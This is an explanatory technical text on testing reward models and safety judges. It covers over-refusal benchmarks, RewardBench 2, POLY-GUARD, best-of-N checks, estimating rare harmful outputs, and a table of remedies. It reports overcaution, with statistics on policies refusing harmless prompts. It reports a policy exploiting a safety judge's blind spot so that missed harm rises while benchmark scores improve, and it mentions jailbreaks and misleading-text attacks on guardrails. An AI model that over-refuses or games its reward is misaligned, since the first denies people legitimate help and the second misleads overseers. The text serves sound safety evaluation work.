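An ordinary reward model has no threshold, so its equivalent of a false alarm is scoring a refusal above a good answer. A policy trained with such scores will tend to over-refuse, turning down harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, it might refuse to tell a novelist how coroners recognise poisoning.

Two public sets of prompts test for this. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 matching unsafe ones, as *RewardAnything* (2025) describes. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) notes that OR-Bench also includes a subset that is still difficult for strong models, and toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything.

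To test a reward model with these prompts, a developer pairs a good answer with a polite refusal for each safe prompt and checks that the model scores the answer higher. The results are best reported alongside those for dangerous prompts, because a model that favours refusals almost everywhere, like the harmlessness-only models described earlier, scores very well on dangerous prompts alone.

A single over-refusal test can miss damage to a policy. Lee, Moon and colleagues (*Jev-as-a-Reward*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy twice with scores from an automatic safety judge, sending uncertain cases to a second judge. The policy refused 8.0% of the safe XSTest prompts before training, 8.0% after one run and 5.2% after the other. On OR-Bench's difficult subset, its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 49.7% and 39.3%, respectively.

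A model can also score as low-risk because it refuses too often or is incompetent. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares language models that AI agents trained. The model with the lowest risk on a safety test refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for a reference model. The untrained base model also did well on that test because it seldom gave a coherent answer.

### What public benchmarks cover

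*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, 450 of them about safety. Each safety prompt, such as a request for instructions for a homemade tattoo gun, comes with one response that rightly declines and three that comply. A reward model passes if it gives the declining response the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The best reward models already score about 97% on the safety prompts, or about 14 mistakes in 450. The benchmark reports one accuracy figure for these prompts, with no breakdown by severity, so a developer can't tell whether the mistakes concern tattoo guns or nerve agents. The safety prompts also don't test for over-refusal, since a model that always favoured refusals would do very well on them.

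Because most recent models declined correctly, Malik and colleagues used deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to produce bad responses. Those responses may be more obviously harmful than the rare failures of a well-trained policy, so a score of 97% may overstate how well a reward model would catch such failures.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs of existing benchmarks to test whether reward models' judgments remained reliable. Nearly all the models it tested had weaknesses on safety, and RewardBench 2 exposed many more of these weaknesses than RM-Bench did. A developer can run a similar test by rewording the examples in the tail set without changing which response is better.

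Jiang and colleagues used ordered pairs that come closer to testing severity, but they do not claim that success on these pairs carries over to pairs built in other ways.

Tests of policies sometimes report harm categories, but the categories are small and their sizes do not reflect severity. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that HarmBench, a collection of requests designed to provoke harmful behaviour, has 100 items about copyright and 56 about chemical or biological harm. Copyright therefore counts nearly twice as much in the average. A policy that passed all 56 chemical and biological items could still fail on up to about 5% of similar requests.

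POLY-GUARD covers more than 400 risk categories, which Kang and colleagues drew from official policies, and includes over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples. They used it to test guardrails and found that a guardrail's F1 scores typically had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across categories. This shows how uneven harm detection can be, but they did not measure it in reward models.

An update can raise a model's average score and improve its performance on rare categories while making it worse on a common one. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average F1 score on categories from Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third version and the fourth.

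POLY-GUARD has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so its precision figures don't apply to ordinary traffic. On its social media examples, the guardrails' average precision was 0.701 and their average recall was 0.479. A guardrail with those figures would flag about 20% of the safe examples. If only 0.1% of examples were unsafe, about one in 430 of its flags would be correct. The safe examples in POLY-GUARD are designed to resemble unsafe ones, so the false-alarm rate in everyday use should be lower.

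Kang and colleagues also tested attacks that add misleading text to an unsafe request. The guardrails resisted these attacks better in categories that the EU's AI Act bans than in less strictly regulated ones. This is encouraging for severe harms, though a legal ban is only a rough sign of severity. None of these benchmarks measures how a reward model judges harms that are both rare and severe, so developers still have to build their own tail set.

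### Why ranking accuracy predicts the policy poorly

A reward model that ranks more pairs correctly doesn't always train a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses the models selected in best-of-N sampling. But none of the seven tasks they used measured safety, so the correlation may not hold for harm.

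The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2 produced almost equally good policies, with average results of about 60. One that scored 72.9 produced a policy averaging 54.5, barely above the starting policy's 54.1. This reward model came from a different base model than the policy, and Malik and colleagues identify such a mismatch as a major reason for poor results.

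Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain another part of the gap. In a simplified setting with one prompt, they show that training pushes the policy towards or away from a response with a strength proportional to

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

An error therefore matters little if the policy is very unlikely to produce the response, or if the response still scores below the policy's average. An error can even help when it gives an acceptable but mediocre response too low a score, because the policy may then reach an excellent response sooner instead of getting stuck on the mediocre one.

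They call other errors harmful if they harm training, regardless of what the response is about. The obvious case is a bad response that gets the highest score. A bad response with a middling score can also slow training if the policy already produces it more often than the best response.

Shang and colleagues used this to define harm-aware ranking accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average on that prompt. Suppose the average is 1.0, the preferred response scores −0.5 and the rejected one scores 0.2. This ranking is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would usually make both responses less likely.

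They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it can't replace testing the trained language model itself.

The formula suggests measuring the share of harmful responses in the tail set that score above the policy's average on the same prompt, because training is likely to reinforce those responses. If refusals score about 1.0 on a dangerous prompt, a harmful response that scores 1.8 is a problem even if an unusually good safe answer scores 2.0.

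Developers should be more careful with the finding that errors on improbable responses barely affect training, because the proof requires the response's starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. A harmful response that appears 5% of the time is too common to meet this condition. The theory also limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so it gives a catastrophe little more weight than an ordinary bad answer. Shang and colleagues weighted pairs by how probable their responses were, but this did not consistently improve predictions. This weighting would also greatly reduce the influence of rare harmful responses, which the test is meant to examine.

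### Best-of-N checks by group

Best-of-N sampling shows how a reward model changes a policy's outputs without training the policy. The developer draws, say, 64 responses to each prompt in the tail set and has people or an independent judge label the harmful ones. The reward model then selects the best response from random subsets of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The Claude.ai researchers used a similar test for disempowering responses.

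Suppose 5% of the responses to a group of prompts are harmful. Random selection from N responses would choose a harmful one 5% of the time, whatever the value of N. At N = 16, a reward model that always avoided the harm would almost never choose a harmful response, while one that always favoured it would choose one 1 − 0.95^16 = 56% of the time. If the rate rises with N in one group and falls in the others, the overall average may still fall.

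The safe look-alikes need the same check, with refusals counted instead of harmful responses. If the policy refuses those prompts 10% of the time and the reward model always scores refusals highest, the refusal rate at N = 16 would be 81%.

### What reinforcement learning can exploit

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so developers also have to test a policy after reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev works like a cost model, and they did not train it on preference pairs.

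Before training, the researchers compared Jev's judgments with human labels. Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence, but never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of the same 30 responses. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed only about three of them. A second automatic judge is therefore a weak check on the first.

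Lee and colleagues then trained some policies using the probability that a response was harmless as the reward, and others using only a pass or fail. With the probability as the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, according to the main reference judge.

With the pass-or-fail reward, they became more common in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. But the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted this reward.

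Most of the increase came from medical and mental-health prompts, where the rate of missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. The increases on other prompts were small and could have been due to chance. However, with another reference judge, there was no significant change on the health prompts.

Human annotators also disagreed with the judges. Two annotators read 200 responses from policies trained with the probability reward. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed and the reference judge flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful. Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful, and two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of them. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so the line between harmful and acceptable may be unclear in these cases. Developers should use automatic judges to find potentially harmful responses,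 but rely on people to estimate the rate of harm.

### Estimating rare outputs

A policy may answer a dangerous prompt safely hundreds of times before it answers harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When they took one response per request, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

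Some of that increase may reflect errors by the automatic judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a test of 10,000 safe responses. People need to check the flagged responses in tests this large.

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is also expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference:

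estimated probability of harm = average of (p/q × harmful)

Here p is the probability that the policy would write the response, q is the probability that the other model would, and "harmful" is 1 or 0. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.1 under the other model. Among 500 responses from the other model, about 50 would be harmful, and each would count as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. With 500 responses from the policy, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

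Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from direct sampling. The method works well only if the other model produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the policy. If the other model rarely produces one of those kinds, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally very large.

They also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. One estimate per prompt is therefore not enough, and every estimate depends on which prompts the developer chose.

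Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make that dependence explicit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by first defining a distribution of prompts. They then estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts reach one level of severity, 10% of those reach the next, and 10% of those the last, the overall probability is 0.1%. They tested the method on overly long and repetitive answers, so its accuracy for harmful ones is unknown.

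To judge a new reward model, a developer can train one policy with the old reward model and one with the new, then compare the estimates for the two policies on the same prompts. But training results also vary between runs, so a comparison based on a single run for each reward model could easily favor the wrong one. In one setting that Lee and colleagues tested, HarmBench requests succeeded 4.0% of the time after one run and 15.3% after another.

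### From test results to remedies

Over-refusal has the most direct remedy, which is to train the reward model on pairs where a safe answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to a needless refusal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes such data. NVIDIA made the refusals from templates, so a reward model trained on similar data may learn to recognise only the templates unless developers vary the wording.

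Rewards can also differ for harmful and harmless prompts. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, it uses a minimum so that a high safety score can't make up for a useless answer. As with Meta's tags, this works only if the system can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

New data can improve one judgment without damaging others. When Liang and colleagues retrained a reward model on pairs it had misjudged, its results on RewardBench's chat and reasoning pairs changed by less than 0.5%. For most of the other remedies in the table, the evidence comes from classifiers or image recognition, so a developer should change one thing at a time and rerun all four test sets.

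| Sign in the tests | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for a group is too wide to compare methods | Too few test pairs, or many from the same prompts | Collect more varied test pairs before changing the model |
| Accuracy is high on the dataset's own labels but low on relabelled pairs | Wrong labels that share a common cause | Correct the labels and retrain at ordinary weight |
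| Tail accuracy is low, but a linear probe ranks the same pairs well | The final layer relies on other features | Retrain the final layer |
| Tail accuracy is low and the probe also fails | The backbone does not represent the harm clearly | Add varied pairs and train the backbone further |
| Gaps grow on rare training pairs but not on held-out ones | Memorisation | Lower the weight and collect new pairs |
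| One harm category lags behind the others | Few training pairs of that type, or a group that mixes different harms | Collect pairs for that category and report it separately |
| Dangerous prompts go well, but refusals beat good answers to safe look-alikes | A general preference for refusals | Add safe answers that beat refusals, and detailed safe answers that beat harmful ones |
| Accuracy on the natural sample falls by more than the limit | Too large a weight, margin or penalty | Reduce it, or move harm into a separate cost model |
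| Rankings hold, but score gaps shrink or grow everywhere | A change of scale | Rescale the scores or readjust the Kullback-Leibler penalty |
| A cost model ranks responses well but blocks too many or too few | A threshold that does not fit the prevalence or the costs | Recheck calibration and reset the threshold |
| The share of harmful selections rises with N | High scores for unusual harmful responses | Label those responses and add them as new pairs |
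| Benchmarks improve after reinforcement learning, but people find more missed harm | The policy exploits a blind spot in the scores | Retrain on the missed cases, and replace pass-or-fail rewards with graded ones |
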